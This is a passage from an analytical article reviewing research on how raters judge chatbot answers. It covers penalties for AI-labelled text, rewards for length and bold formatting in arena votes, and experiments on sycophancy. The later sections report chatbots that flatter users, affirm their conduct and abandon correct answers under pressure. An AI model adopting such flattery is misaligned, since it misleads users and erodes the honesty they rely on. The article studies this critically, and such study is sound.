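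Comparing people with more and less experience gives an indirect clue. In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) collected 407 short essays and stories. Some writers worked alone, some used ChatGPT to polish their drafts, and some let it write the first draft. Another 786 people rated the pieces from one to five stars, and about half of these raters learned beforehand how much AI had contributed.

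The results conflict on whether the penalty fades with familiarity. When ChatGPT had written the first draft, the drop in ratings came mainly from raters who said they knew ChatGPT less well, who took off 0.39 stars for essays and 0.28 for stories. For polished stories, the drop came mainly from raters who knew ChatGPT better, who took off 0.26 stars (95% interval 0.05 to 0.47).

Raters reported their familiarity with ChatGPT only once, and those who knew it well may have differed from the others in age, occupation or attitude to technology. The results can't show how one person changes over time, but they do give a reason to doubt that people who are better at recognizing AI text necessarily mark it down more.

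### When the rater already knows it is AI

Label experiments measure how people judge AI text when a human could have written it. People who rate chatbot answers, however, know that a machine wrote every answer. If machine authorship alone lowers an answer's score by 20 points, both answers in an arena battle lose 20 points and the voter's choice stays the same.

The penalty may also depend on readers' uncertainty about who wrote the text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of how readers voice suspicions in Amazon reviews, describes earlier research on the "Replicant Effect", in which people trusted AI-written text less where they believed that AI had written only some of the content. Readers face that mix in Amazon's bookshop but not on a chatbot's own website.

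People also probably don't want authenticity from every kind of answer. A reader may feel cheated on learning that no one lived through the events in a memoir, but few would feel that way about instructions for descaling a kettle. Most of the label experiments used creative writing, though Zhu and colleagues also found a large effect for summaries and Wikipedia introductions.

Voters who penalize a chatbot answer for how it sounds would have to be reacting to its style rather than to its machine authorship. A voter might think that one answer sounds like a stock chatbot reply and the other seems to address the question. Voters could take stock phrasing as a sign of a generic answer, or they could simply find it tiresome. Label experiments can't measure a reaction to style, because they keep the text the same and change only what people believe about its author.

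### Expert judges, lay judges and a change of style

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) varied the style and did not tell the judges who had written each passage. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all of whom had or were studying for a master's degree in creative writing, to imitate fifty well-known authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task from the same instructions, which described the author's style and included twenty sample passages. This method, in-context prompting, does not change the model itself.

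The writers then served as expert judges, though never of their own work, alongside 131 lay judges. Three experts and five lay judges compared each pair of passages, and the majority in each group decided. The experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of the 150 pairs. The lay judges preferred it in 44.0%, which is too close to an even split, with 150 pairs, to show a consistent preference for AI writing. Chakrabarty and Dhillon report such a preference in their abstract, but in their results they describe the lay judges as having no clear preference.

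Chakrabarty and Dhillon also fine-tuned GPT-4o for thirty living authors, training it further on each author's books. The experts now preferred the AI passage in 62.2% of 90 pairs, and the lay judges preferred it in 68.9%. When the judges also saw the original author's passage and chose the closer imitation, the experts also switched from favoring the human version 72.0% of the time to favoring the AI version 81.1% of the time.

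This reversal suggests that the experts had objected to a particular style rather than to all machine writing. Chakrabarty and Dhillon think fine-tuning may have removed the clichés, awkward phrases and ornate language that had set the AI text apart. The fine-tuned set of pairs covers fewer authors and only one of the three models, but these differences probably don't explain all of such a large change.

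The judges' written reasons help explain why the lay judges did not share the objection. Lay judges praised passages that flowed well or were easy to follow. One complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for them. Experts wrote more about the narrator's point of view, imagery and sentence structure, and they often singled out the same line as a strength or a flaw. The experts also agreed with one another more about writing quality. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.41 to 0.67, compared with 0.07 to 0.22 for the lay judges.

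The result is less useful for judging the effect of experience with chatbots. The experts differed from the lay judges in their literary training, and nothing shows that they had read more chatbot prose. It is also unclear whether they marked passages down because they recognized AI text or because they disliked clichés, whoever wrote them. They did not have to guess who wrote each passage. In interviews some weeks later, several were shocked to learn that they had chosen AI text, and one reported having expected to be better at telling the difference. Some experts evidently believed that they could recognize AI prose, but they may not have been looking for it while judging.

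### Liking chatbot prose

Many people like the way chatbots write, at least when they don't know a chatbot was involved. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political questions. A chatbot then produced a version of each paragraph, which the writer could edit. More than 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated the AI-assisted versions 9.5 points clearer, 8.7 points more relevant and 23.4 points more informative. The writers preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases.

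People could also come to like chatbot prose more as they read more of it, through what psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. In experiments from 1968, Robert Zajonc found that people judged nonsense words, invented written characters and photographs of faces more favorably the more often they had seen them. After three years of chatbot answers with brisk openings and tidy paragraphs, many of them long and partly in bold, a reader may feel that this is what a good answer looks like.

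Röttger and colleagues show that readers rate AI-assisted text highly, but their experiment compares kinds of text rather than readers with different amounts of exposure to chatbot prose. Li, Liang and colleagues found that people who knew ChatGPT well penalized AI drafts less than others did. Those people could have grown more comfortable with AI prose, but the result would fit equally well if people who dislike AI writing avoid ChatGPT and so never get to know it. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to assign people to read more or less chatbot prose and then compare their ratings.

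In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, the essayist Max Read argues that people in blind tests may choose AI text because they think a person wrote it. He draws on a 2024 study of poetry by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, whose participants identified the author correctly only 46.6% of the time. Scoring below chance means they sensed some difference between the two kinds of poem but misread it. They took the simpler AI poems for human work and the harder human poems for machine-made nonsense.

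If Read is right, some of the apparent preference for AI prose comes from readers who prefer human writing and mistake AI text for it. That preference could disappear once they learned what actually distinguishes the two. Zhu and colleagues found that workers' blind guesses about authorship were related to their preferences. But the workers had to guess just before choosing, which may have prompted them to consider authorship when they otherwise wouldn't have. Readers can also prefer a text because it is clear, without thinking about who wrote it.

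### How better recognition can reverse a preference

A made-up example shows what these forces do together. Suppose that a typical chatbot style is worth 6 extra points out of 100 because it reads smoothly, but a rater who recognizes it takes off 20 points. If a share $p$ of raters recognize the style, its average effect on the score is

$$6 - 20p$$

Chatbot style gains an average of 4 points when 10% of raters recognize it and loses 4 when 50% do. The effect turns from positive to negative at 30%, even though the value of smooth prose and the penalty for recognized AI style stay the same.

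In this example, raters who don't recognize the style give it 6 extra points, and those who do take off 14 overall. The +4 and −4 are averages that no individual rater gives, and the average falls because the share of raters who recognize the style grows. The same fall could come from raters learning the tells, which is a taste change, or from experienced chatbot users replacing newcomers among the raters, which is a pool change.

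Pairwise votes and average scores would also turn against the chatbot style at different times. Suppose raters choose between this answer and an equally good one in a plainer style, and that everyone who recognizes the chatbot style votes against it while everyone else votes for it. At 30% recognition the two answers have the same average score, but the chatbot style still wins 70% of the votes. It starts losing the vote only when more than half of the raters recognize it. An arena could therefore show a clear preference for a style that had already stopped earning higher scores where raters grade each answer separately.

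When raters compare AI text with human text, false alarms matter as well, because a rater who wrongly suspects the human text takes points off that too. The AI text's average advantage is then

$$6 - 20(h - f)$$

where $h$ is the share of AI texts that raters flag and $f$ is the share of human texts that they flag by mistake. Russell and colleagues' infrequent users flagged both kinds of article at almost the same rate, so a 20-point penalty would cost the AI text only about 1 point relative to the human one. It would keep an advantage of 5 points. With the frequent users' rates, the penalty would cost it nearly 18 points, leaving it almost 12 points behind. Suspicion hurts AI text in a comparison only when it is accurate.

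The penalty could also change. If people became more relaxed about AI prose as they got better at spotting it, and took off only 8 points when they did, then 50% recognition would leave the style with an average gain of 2 points. Experience could raise or lower the rating of the same answer, depending on whether recognition grows faster than the penalty shrinks. Unlike these changes, a general rise in standards would lower the scores of plain answers too.

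### Writers who avoid the tells

Once a feature is widely known as a sign of chatbot prose, writers may start to avoid it. Read says that social media users now deride and distrust dashes and the "not X but Y" construction, although both were ordinary marks of good prose a few years ago. He expects people to value clumsier writing as a sign of a human author. This is one essayist's impression, and he gives no figures for how many writers have changed their habits.

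Röttger and colleagues found that writers edited a chatbot's paragraph only 23% of the time, even though the task was to revise it until it reflected their opinion. Most of the edits were small. Writers did not edit more when warned that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, or when warned that it tends to make writing seem clearer. However, the warnings didn't mention stock phrases, and nobody was going to accuse these participants of using AI, so they had much less reason than a student or job applicant to remove the signs of it.

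Even clear evidence that writers avoid the tells of chatbot prose would be weak evidence of what raters like. An applicant who removes every dash from a cover letter is guessing what the employer dislikes, and the employer may not care about dashes. Writers could all avoid a phrase because they think readers despise it, even if most readers never notice it. Some writers may only be trying to get past detection software. The tells can also become rarer because developers train them out of new models, with no change in writers or readers.

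If people stop using a word that chatbots still overuse, the word becomes a more reliable sign of AI, and raters who know the sign make fewer false accusations. If chatbots also drop the word, it no longer helps raters recognize AI. A rater who learned to recognize the chatbot prose of 2023 may then give a high score to a 2026 answer written in a different style, while disliking the old style as much as before.

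## Longer and more formatted answers: what voters reward

Length and formatting are easier to study than stock phrases, because a program can count the words, headers and bold passages in every answer. Voters on Chatbot Arena tended to choose the longer answer in 2024, and voters on the French site Compar:IA tend to choose longer answers with more bold text. It is less clear whether this tendency has weakened, because researchers at the two sites measured different features in different units.

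### Length mattered most in 2024

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (Li and colleagues, 2024) reported Chatbot Arena's first style coefficients, obtained by adding style terms to the site's ranking model. With all four features included, the coefficient was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival therefore had about 28% higher odds of winning. If the two models were equally strong, the longer answer would win about 56% of the votes. One standard deviation more bold text raised the odds by 2%.

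Much of the apparent taste for formatting disappeared once LMSYS controlled for length. Without that control, the coefficients were 0.111 for lists and 0.056 for bold text, three to four times as large as with it. Long answers usually contain more lists, so when length is left out, the coefficient for lists includes some of the effect of length. Adding the formatting features only lowered the coefficient for length from 0.267 to 0.249.

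LMSYS wanted to know why OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. Style explained part of the difference. After LMSYS adjusted the rankings for style, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini, from Elon Musk's xAI, from 6th to 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

The site later became its own company, first called LMArena and now Arena, which also studied tone. It found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers even lost narrowly to very negative ones, perhaps because some visitors ask a chatbot to make fun of them. These are raw win rates, so they also reflect how strong the models that write cheerfully are overall.

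### Bold text and length in the French votes

Zilinskas and colleagues analyzed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA's July 2026 release, leaving out ties. Some visitors keep chatting after they vote, so the researchers measured only the text on the screen when they voted. The table shows how the odds of winning change when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival. All estimates control for which models were competing.

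| Feature | Feature alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |

The last column comes from the joint model, which uses the 127,092 votes with complete measurements and limits the influence of extreme differences. The estimate for bold text falls just as clearly on those votes alone.

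Lists no longer have a detectable effect in the joint model. Bold text still has a clear effect, though it is almost half smaller than it first appeared. Because these features tend to occur together, Zilinskas and colleagues warn against treating any of the figures as the effect of one feature alone.

The 8.3% for length probably understates how much longer answers gain. The joint model also includes the number of different words in an answer divided by its total number of words. This ratio falls as an answer grows, because common words repeat. Its coefficient is strongly negative (−26.3%), so a longer answer gains from its lower ratio as well as from its length, and the 8.3% covers only the gain from length. When Zilinskas and colleagues add length to the formatting features without the language measures, length has the largest coefficient.

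Voters gave bold text much less weight in longer conversations. In the model with formatting alone, bold text raised the odds of winning by 30.1% when people voted after one question and by 7.4% when they voted after two or more. When the model also included length and language, the figures were 15.8% and 3.1%. The effect of length fell less, from 10.9% to 7.7%, and that difference could be due to chance.

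Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that bold text helps readers find the main points when they have little else to judge by. In later turns, voters also see how well each model follows instructions and responds to corrections. This is only a hypothesis. People choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different tasks or have received different first answers. About 89% of the votes came after a single question, and the data don't show the same voter losing interest in bold text during a conversation.

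### Longer answers may deserve to win

All these figures are associations, and longer answers may win because they are more complete. Someone who asks whether they can deduct the cost of a home office, for example, needs the exceptions as well as the rule. If many votes favor longer answers for this reason, adjusting an arena's scores for length removes some of the quality the scores are meant to measure.

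Adjusting for style can change the rankings a lot. On Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, it moved OpenAI's GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508, a French model, from 2nd to 28th. Zilinskas and colleagues found that adjusting a ranking for formatting made it agree slightly less well with each of seven tests of ability that don't rely on votes. The correlation with the broadest test, the Epoch Capabilities Index, fell from 0.717 to 0.703. These differences could be due to chance, and the index didn't cover GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, but the comparison gives no sign that the adjustment removes only bias.

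Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), who studied rising rejections on Chatbot Arena, also compared answers by length in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. They used PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people talked to chatbots and scored each answer from 1 to 100. In the first turn, up to four different models answered the same prompt, and an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, after adjustment for the model and other features of the text. In later turns, participants scored two answers from the same model, so neither answer benefited from a stronger model, and length was still worth 1.84 points. Even this comparison doesn't isolate a taste for length, because a model's longer answer may also be its more complete one.

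The association also holds among experts. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 26,804 comparisons by more than 736 clinicians, who chose between answers to medical questions without knowing which models wrote them. The winning answers tended to be longer, which the researchers call a verbosity bias.

Elhassan and colleagues examined how well different features predicted the clinicians' choices in 5,168 of the comparisons. Their measure of fit is 0 when the features don't help and approaches 1 as the predictions become perfect. Length, clarity and completeness together reached 0.588, slightly more than the 0.551 for accuracy and harmlessness. The 0.588 doesn't isolate the effect of length, because it also reflects the clinicians' own scores for clarity and completeness, and a complete answer to a medical question is often a better one.

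The clinicians rarely chose an answer they had scored as less accurate (2.1% of cases) or more harmful (4.0%). But the chosen answer scored no higher than the other for accuracy in 39.0% of cases and no higher for harmlessness in 46.0%, so length and presentation could have decided many of the choices.

Clinicians gave failing marks for accuracy to 49.6% of the longer answers and 24.1% of the shorter ones, so a doctor who took length as a sign of accuracy would often be wrong. The extra words may not have caused the errors, because difficult cases may call for longer answers, and failures were also more common when the case description was long.

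### Who asks for shorter answers

People who complain about long-winded chatbots may still vote for long answers, so it helps to compare their requests with their votes. Chen and colleagues used a set of rules to search the comments that PRISM's participants could write after each conversation. They found that 7% of participants had asked at least once for shorter or more concise answers, while 24% had asked for longer or more detailed ones. They also found that 12% had praised brevity and 32% had praised detail. Some participants were in more than one group.

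These percentages are probably too low, and the ratio between them is uncertain, because the rules used to flag requests missed many of them. An independent coder read a sample of the comments and found that about three quarters of the flagged requests were genuine, but that the rules had found only about a fifth of all requests. The rules often missed indirect requests, such as a wish for more examples.

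More importantly, the conversations date from late 2023, and the researchers who collected them had capped the length of the answers. The median answer had 57 words, so it isn't surprising that people wanted more detail. The median Compar:IA answer has 691 tokens, several times as much text, and the same participants might well ask for less if they got answers that long. The 7% and 24% are therefore weak evidence of what people want from chatbots in 2026.

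Participants who more often asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight when rating answers. The estimate implies that someone who asked for a shorter answer in all their other conversations would give length roughly no weight, though this extrapolates to an extreme case. The link also held when Chen and colleagues counted only requests made before the rated conversation. The general priorities participants stated at the start, such as factual or creative answers, didn't reliably predict how much they rewarded length.

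Participants also differed a good deal in how much they rewarded length. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spreads their scores, the average weight on length was 0.23, and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. If these weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people score an answer lower for being longer. An arena that attracted more of these people would record a smaller reward for length even if nobody's tastes had changed.

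### How a taste can seem to fade

Raters' tastes can also seem to change when only the answers have changed. In the French data, one standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% among shorter answers but by 6.3% among longer ones. This makes sense if readers value what the extra words contain. Fifty more words may add a missing step to a sixty-word recipe, but in a thousand-word answer they are more likely to add a second example or a closing summary.

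Now suppose that half of an arena's contests are between short answers. Chatbots then become wordier, until short answers make up only a fifth of the contests. Voters respond to each kind of answer exactly as before. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives

$$0.5\ln(1.446) + 0.5\ln(1.063) \approx 0.215$$

$$0.2\ln(1.446) + 0.8\ln(1.063) \approx 0.123$$

These correspond to increases in the odds of about 24% and 13%. Someone who saw only the two averages would conclude that voters' preference for longer answers had fallen by almost half.

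This calculation is an approximation, because a regression doesn't give every contest equal weight. Zilinskas and colleagues split their answers at the median length, yet their estimate for all answers is 8.3%, far below the 24% simple average of the two halves. Long answers tend to differ by more tokens, and larger differences have more influence on the regression. The direction of the change in the example is therefore more reliable than its size.

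The same thing can happen with bold text if people hold longer conversations. Based on the French estimates and the same kind of average, bold text is worth about 27% when 11% of votes come after more than one question, and would be worth about 18% if that share rose to half.

A different mix of questions would also change the overall rewards for bold text and length. Zilinskas and colleagues estimate that bold text raises the odds by 63.7% in conversations about politics and government but by 15.0% in those about education. For translations, the estimate is −11.8%, although the data are too sparse to exclude a positive effect. An influx of students at the start of term could therefore lower the overall reward for bold text. In PRISM, length had more weight after longer prompts, so visitors who learned to write detailed prompts would raise the reward for length.

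Analysts can reduce these effects by estimating the coefficient separately for short and long answers, first and later turns, and each type of question. They also have to use a fixed number of tokens or bold phrases as the unit, rather than a standard deviation.

### The search for a trend

Arena has collected votes since 2023, so it would be the natural source for a record of style coefficients. In its published leaderboard history, Arena reports that the average score of the top five models rose from a little over 1,000 to nearly 1,500. These scores measure the models' strength, not voters' taste in style. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which begins in July 2025, lists new models and changes of method but gives no coefficients for length or formatting.

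The changelog shows why old and new coefficients would be hard to compare. In July 2025, Arena began to give less weight to frequently repeated pairings. A month later, it stopped adjusting its search ranking for style by default, because it had noticed that style has different effects when models look up information online. In May 2026, it started to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into contests between two models. The questions in those chats are longer and harder, and more of them concern programming. Any of these changes could alter a style coefficient. Rankings on other sites don't solve the problem, because each has its own method. Scale AI, for example, also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load.

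The 2024 figures can't be compared directly with the French ones, so they don't show that the reward for one standard deviation of length fell from 28% to 8%, or that the reward for bold text rose from 2% to 11%. LMSYS used relative differences, while Zilinskas and colleagues used raw ones. The French model also includes language measures that account for part of the effect of length. The languages, the voters and most of the chatbots differ too.

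The French study can't show a trend on its own, either. Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether their results depended on a few unusual weeks by repeatedly drawing whole weeks of votes at random, some of them several times, and estimating the coefficients again from each draw. In the model with formatting alone, the estimate for bold text stayed at 19.0%, with a slightly wider 95% interval of 15.2% to 23.6%. Each draw mixes early and late weeks, so the procedure can't show whether voters rewarded bold text more at the beginning than at the end.

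No study described here shows whether the reward for longer answers is shrinking or holding steady. PRISM and the clinical data each provide one estimate for one period. In the French votes, longer answers and answers with bold text still win more often, so voters in general probably haven't turned against them, but these votes don't rule out a smaller reward than in earlier years.

Researchers could learn more from existing data. The French votes are dated, so anyone with access could estimate the coefficients for each quarter, using the same pairs of frozen models and fixed ranges of length. For Chatbot Arena, LMArena has released the full text of 140,000 conversations from 2025 and the code behind its rankings, so an analyst could apply one definition of length to these and to earlier votes.

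PRISM offers rarer data, ratings from the same people two years apart, because researchers brought back 530 of its participants for a follow-up called PRISM-X. Chen and colleagues cite the follow-up's finding that training a model on one person's ratings worked only marginally better than training it on everyone's. The repeated ratings could also show whether individuals came to reward length less, provided that the analysis accounted for the different answers they read the second time.

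Separating a taste for length from a taste for completeness requires an experiment. LMSYS and Zilinskas et al. both call for one that randomly varies how an answer looks. Bold text and headers are simple to vary, since a site can show the same words with or without them. Length is harder to vary alone, because cutting an answer usually removes some of its content. Researchers could add padding, such as a restatement of the question, and repeat the test with the same answers in later years. If voters came to reject the padded version more often, that would be direct evidence of a declining taste for verbosity.

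## Praise and agreement: what people choose in experiments

Flattery is harder for a program to count than bold passages because it depends on what the user said and did, so researchers usually control it themselves. They instruct one chatbot to take the user's side and another to hold back or object, then compare how people rate them. This comparison measures sycophancy preference, the extent to which raters choose a sycophantic answer over a less sycophantic one or score it higher. In these experiments, people prefer a chatbot that affirms them to one that criticizes them or stays neutral. When the alternative is an ordinary chatbot, extra sycophancy does not increase people's preference for a chatbot and may slightly reduce it.

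In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues studied agreement in human preference data, the kind of comparisons that developers use to train models. Naveed and Fain's *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites that work as evidence that raters can favor answers that agree with the user even when those answers are no more truthful. But an answer that agrees with the user may also be clearer or more complete, and experiments can come closer to varying only the agreement.

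### Affirmed or told they were wrong

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong each time, though participants didn't know this. Each participant read one reply, which either sided with them or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own, such as a time they had excluded someone, and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds.

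Participants rated the affirming replies about 9 to 15% higher for quality. In the live chat, the gain was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.27 to 0.66). People who chatted with the affirming chatbot also trusted it 8 to 9% more, and their stated likelihood of using it again was 13% higher. These effects are consistent but moderate. Judging from the width of the interval, quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so if you picked one person from each group at random, the one with the affirming chatbot would give the higher rating about 59% of the time.

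In the live chat, hidden instructions told the comparison chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, while the other chatbot treated them as reasonable and justified. If someone had left a friend off a guest list, one chatbot would defend the decision and the other would condemn it. The affirming chatbot's higher ratings therefore reflect both a liking for affirmation and a dislike of condemnation. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

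Many participants may not have noticed any flattery. They often described the affirming chatbot as objective, fair or honest. In the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants described the disapproving chatbot this way about as often. A rater who takes affirmation for an independent judgment has no reason to mark it down as flattery. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may shift once people can see the sycophancy, much as people stop trusting a friend whose affirmations turn out to be insincere.

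People rated advice more highly when it affirmed them, even if they were told that a machine had written it. The preprint covered 1,604 people in two experiments, and the 2026 version added one in which 801 people read a reply that supposedly came from either a person or an AI system. Participants rated its quality 0.64 points higher when they believed a person had written it, and 0.90 points higher when it affirmed them. Readers in other experiments also gave lower ratings to stories labeled as AI-written.

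### A choice of three chatbots

An affirming chatbot also does well against a neutral one. In the last study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people described a personal situation and discussed it for three turns with each of three chatbots, labelled only as Models A, B and C. One affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. Asked which chatbot they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the affirming one, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance.

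Everyone who picked the affirming chatbot presumably preferred it to each of the other two, so it would have won at least 54.6% of the vote against either one alone.

People's reasons for their choice had little to do with the quality of the advice. Those who chose the affirming chatbot were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging chatbot to say that it was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often said that it gave the most objective advice. The three groups were about equally likely to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. A site that asked "Which gave better advice?" might therefore record a smaller preference for affirmation than one that asked "Which would you like to keep talking to?"

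Another study in the same series found a similar split in scores. Its 391 participants talked to either the affirming or the neutral chatbot. The affirming one scored 0.73 standard deviations higher for recognizing participants' strengths and validating them, and 0.54 higher for understanding and care. The difference for practical advice and new perspectives was 0.07, which could be due to chance.

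All the chatbots ran on the same version of GPT-4o, but language models tend to affirm users even without being told to, so a second request to the model removed any remaining validating language from the neutral replies. This may also have made those replies less natural or less warm. More importantly, participants couldn't choose an ordinary chatbot. The neutral one affirmed users less than the chatbots people use every day, so the experiment doesn't show whether people want more affirmation than they already get.

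### Against an ordinary chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, made that comparison. In March 2026, 1,510 people in the United States each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to invest some money or how much of $3 to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions, they then talked for a few minutes with a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT. For others, the chatbot had one additional instruction, to help them feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. They made the rest without a chatbot. Participants knew that the chatbots might differ in style but not that the difference was sycophancy.

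With the additional instruction, the share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the participant's leaning rose from 62% to 77%, and the replies became more agreeable and flattering on all thirty decisions. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly lower on five-point scales, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 points for enjoyment. They could also ask for the same chatbot or a different one in a later conversation, knowing that the researchers would carry out some of these requests. About 65% wanted the same one. Extra sycophancy lowered that share by 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

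These differences are tiny. Participants cared more about which model they were talking to, rating GPT-5.2 more useful than the older GPT-4o by 0.18 points. But the experiment included about 10,000 conversations, enough to detect even a small preference for extra sycophancy, and none appeared.

The more sycophantic chatbot may have fared worse because it was less informative. The ordinary chatbot moved people's decisions away from their initial leanings and reduced their errors on problems with a correct answer. The more sycophantic one appeared to reduce errors by less, even though it made participants more certain of their decisions.

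Naveed and Fain tested four chatbots built on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. The ordinary one had no special instructions. The "objective" one was told to put accuracy first and to disagree respectfully when appropriate. A mildly sycophantic one looked for reasons why the user's view was sensible and raised concerns gently, and a strongly sycophantic one agreed even when that made it less accurate. Each of 200 people discussed three proposals, including a four-day working week, with one of the chatbots and then rated it.

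The objective chatbot received the lowest ratings. Satisfaction with it averaged 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary chatbot. After statistical adjustment, it also scored 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one on respect and 0.52 lower on trust. The two sycophantic chatbots did no better than the ordinary one. Their adjusted satisfaction scores were 0.12 and 0.17 points lower, but neither difference is statistically significant. With about 50 people per chatbot, the study could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Conlon and Schwardmann found.

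Naveed and Fain also ran automated tests in which a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers to factual questions. The objective chatbot ended with the right answer in 81.9% of cases, the ordinary one in 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one in 8.7%. Yet people who discussed policy with the strongly sycophantic chatbot rated it about as highly as others rated the ordinary one. These raters never saw the factual tests, and a debate about the working week has no correct answers to check against, so their ratings don't show that people knowingly accept errors. It is also unclear whether raters marked the objective chatbot down for disagreeing or for how it worded its disagreement.

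### Ordinary chatbots are already agreeable

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments compared sycophantic chatbots with different alternatives.

| Experiment | More sycophantic chatbot | Alternative | Result for the more sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Defends the user's actions | Condemns the user's actions | Quality 0.46 points higher out of 7 |
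| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, choice of three | Affirms the user's views | One neutral and one challenging chatbot | 54.6% chose it |
| Naveed and Fain | Strongly sycophantic | Objective | Satisfaction 0.52 points higher out of 5 |
| Naveed and Fain | Strongly sycophantic | Ordinary | No significant difference in satisfaction |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Builds confidence in the user's leaning | Ordinary | Usefulness 0.07 points lower out of 5 |

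The sycophantic chatbot does better in the first three rows, where the alternative was made critical, neutral or strictly objective, but not in the last two, where the alternative is an ordinary chatbot. The topics could explain part of this pattern, since people may want support in a quarrel but information for an investment. However, Naveed and Fain made both kinds of comparison with the same topics and model, and still found a clear gap between the sycophantic and objective chatbots but no detectable gap between the sycophantic and ordinary ones. The choice of baseline is therefore the best-supported explanation for the conflicting results.

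Ordinary chatbots are far from neutral. Cheng and colleagues compared the advice of eleven models with human advice on personal questions, counting only replies that clearly approved or disapproved of what the user had done or planned to do. The humans approved in 39% of cases. Their headline figure is that the models affirmed users "49% more often than humans", and Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported that a chatbot is 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm a user's view.

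The 49% figure appears to be a difference in percentage points. In the study's chart, each model's bar shows how far its approval rate is from the human rate of 39%, and the average distance is 48. The technology site The Decoder reads these distances as percentage points, ranging from 38 to 55. The models therefore approved in about 87% of cases, more than twice the human rate. If they had approved 49% more often in relative terms, their rate would have been only about 58%.

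Cheng and colleagues also checked that the affirming chatbot in their live chat endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do. Conlon and Schwardmann found that their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model on the market. So the chatbot that Cheng's team called sycophantic may have been much like Conlon and Schwardmann's baseline, although the teams measured sycophancy differently. If so, their results are compatible, and people prefer the usual amount of affirmation to condemnation but don't want more than that.

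### Whether liking peaks at a moderate dose

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to users' "bliss point", the amount of validation they like best. In a simple version of this idea, liking falls away evenly on both sides of an ideal dose $s^*$:

$$L(s) = -c\,(s - s^*)^2$$

Here $s$ is the amount of sycophancy and $c$ is a positive number that sets how quickly liking falls. When people compare a dose $s_1$ with a larger dose $s_2$, the difference in liking is

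$$L(s_2) - L(s_1) = c\,(s_2 - s_1)(2s^* - s_1 - s_2)$$

Raters choosing between two chatbots prefer the more sycophantic one if the average of the two chatbots' sycophancy levels is below the raters' ideal. Suppose the ideal is 6 on a ten-point scale. Raters would prefer a chatbot at 6 to a condemning one at 1, but they would prefer an ordinary chatbot at 6 to one at 9. They would also prefer a chatbot at 7 to a neutral one at 3, even though 7 is more than they want. Raters with the same taste can therefore strongly prefer sycophancy in one experiment and dislike it in another.

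The data fit this curve, but they don't prove that liking peaks. Liking could also rise with flattery up to the level of an ordinary chatbot and then stay flat, which would explain Naveed and Fain's ratings equally well. The main evidence for a decline beyond that level is the small drop that Conlon and Schwardmann measured, and less informative advice could have caused it.

Testing for a peak would require several clearly different levels of the same behavior. Naveed and Fain used four chatbots, but the mildly and strongly sycophantic ones both validated users in about 94% of test replies. The strongly sycophantic one differed mainly in other ways, such as accepting the user's assumptions more often and siding with both parties to the same conflict. So the two may have felt similar to someone who mainly wanted reassurance.

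The average could also be near zero because some people want more affirmation than an ordinary chatbot gives and others want less. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants each had at least three conversations with the ordinary chatbot and three with the more sycophantic one, so the data could show whether some of them consistently preferred the more sycophantic one.

### Agreement without compliments

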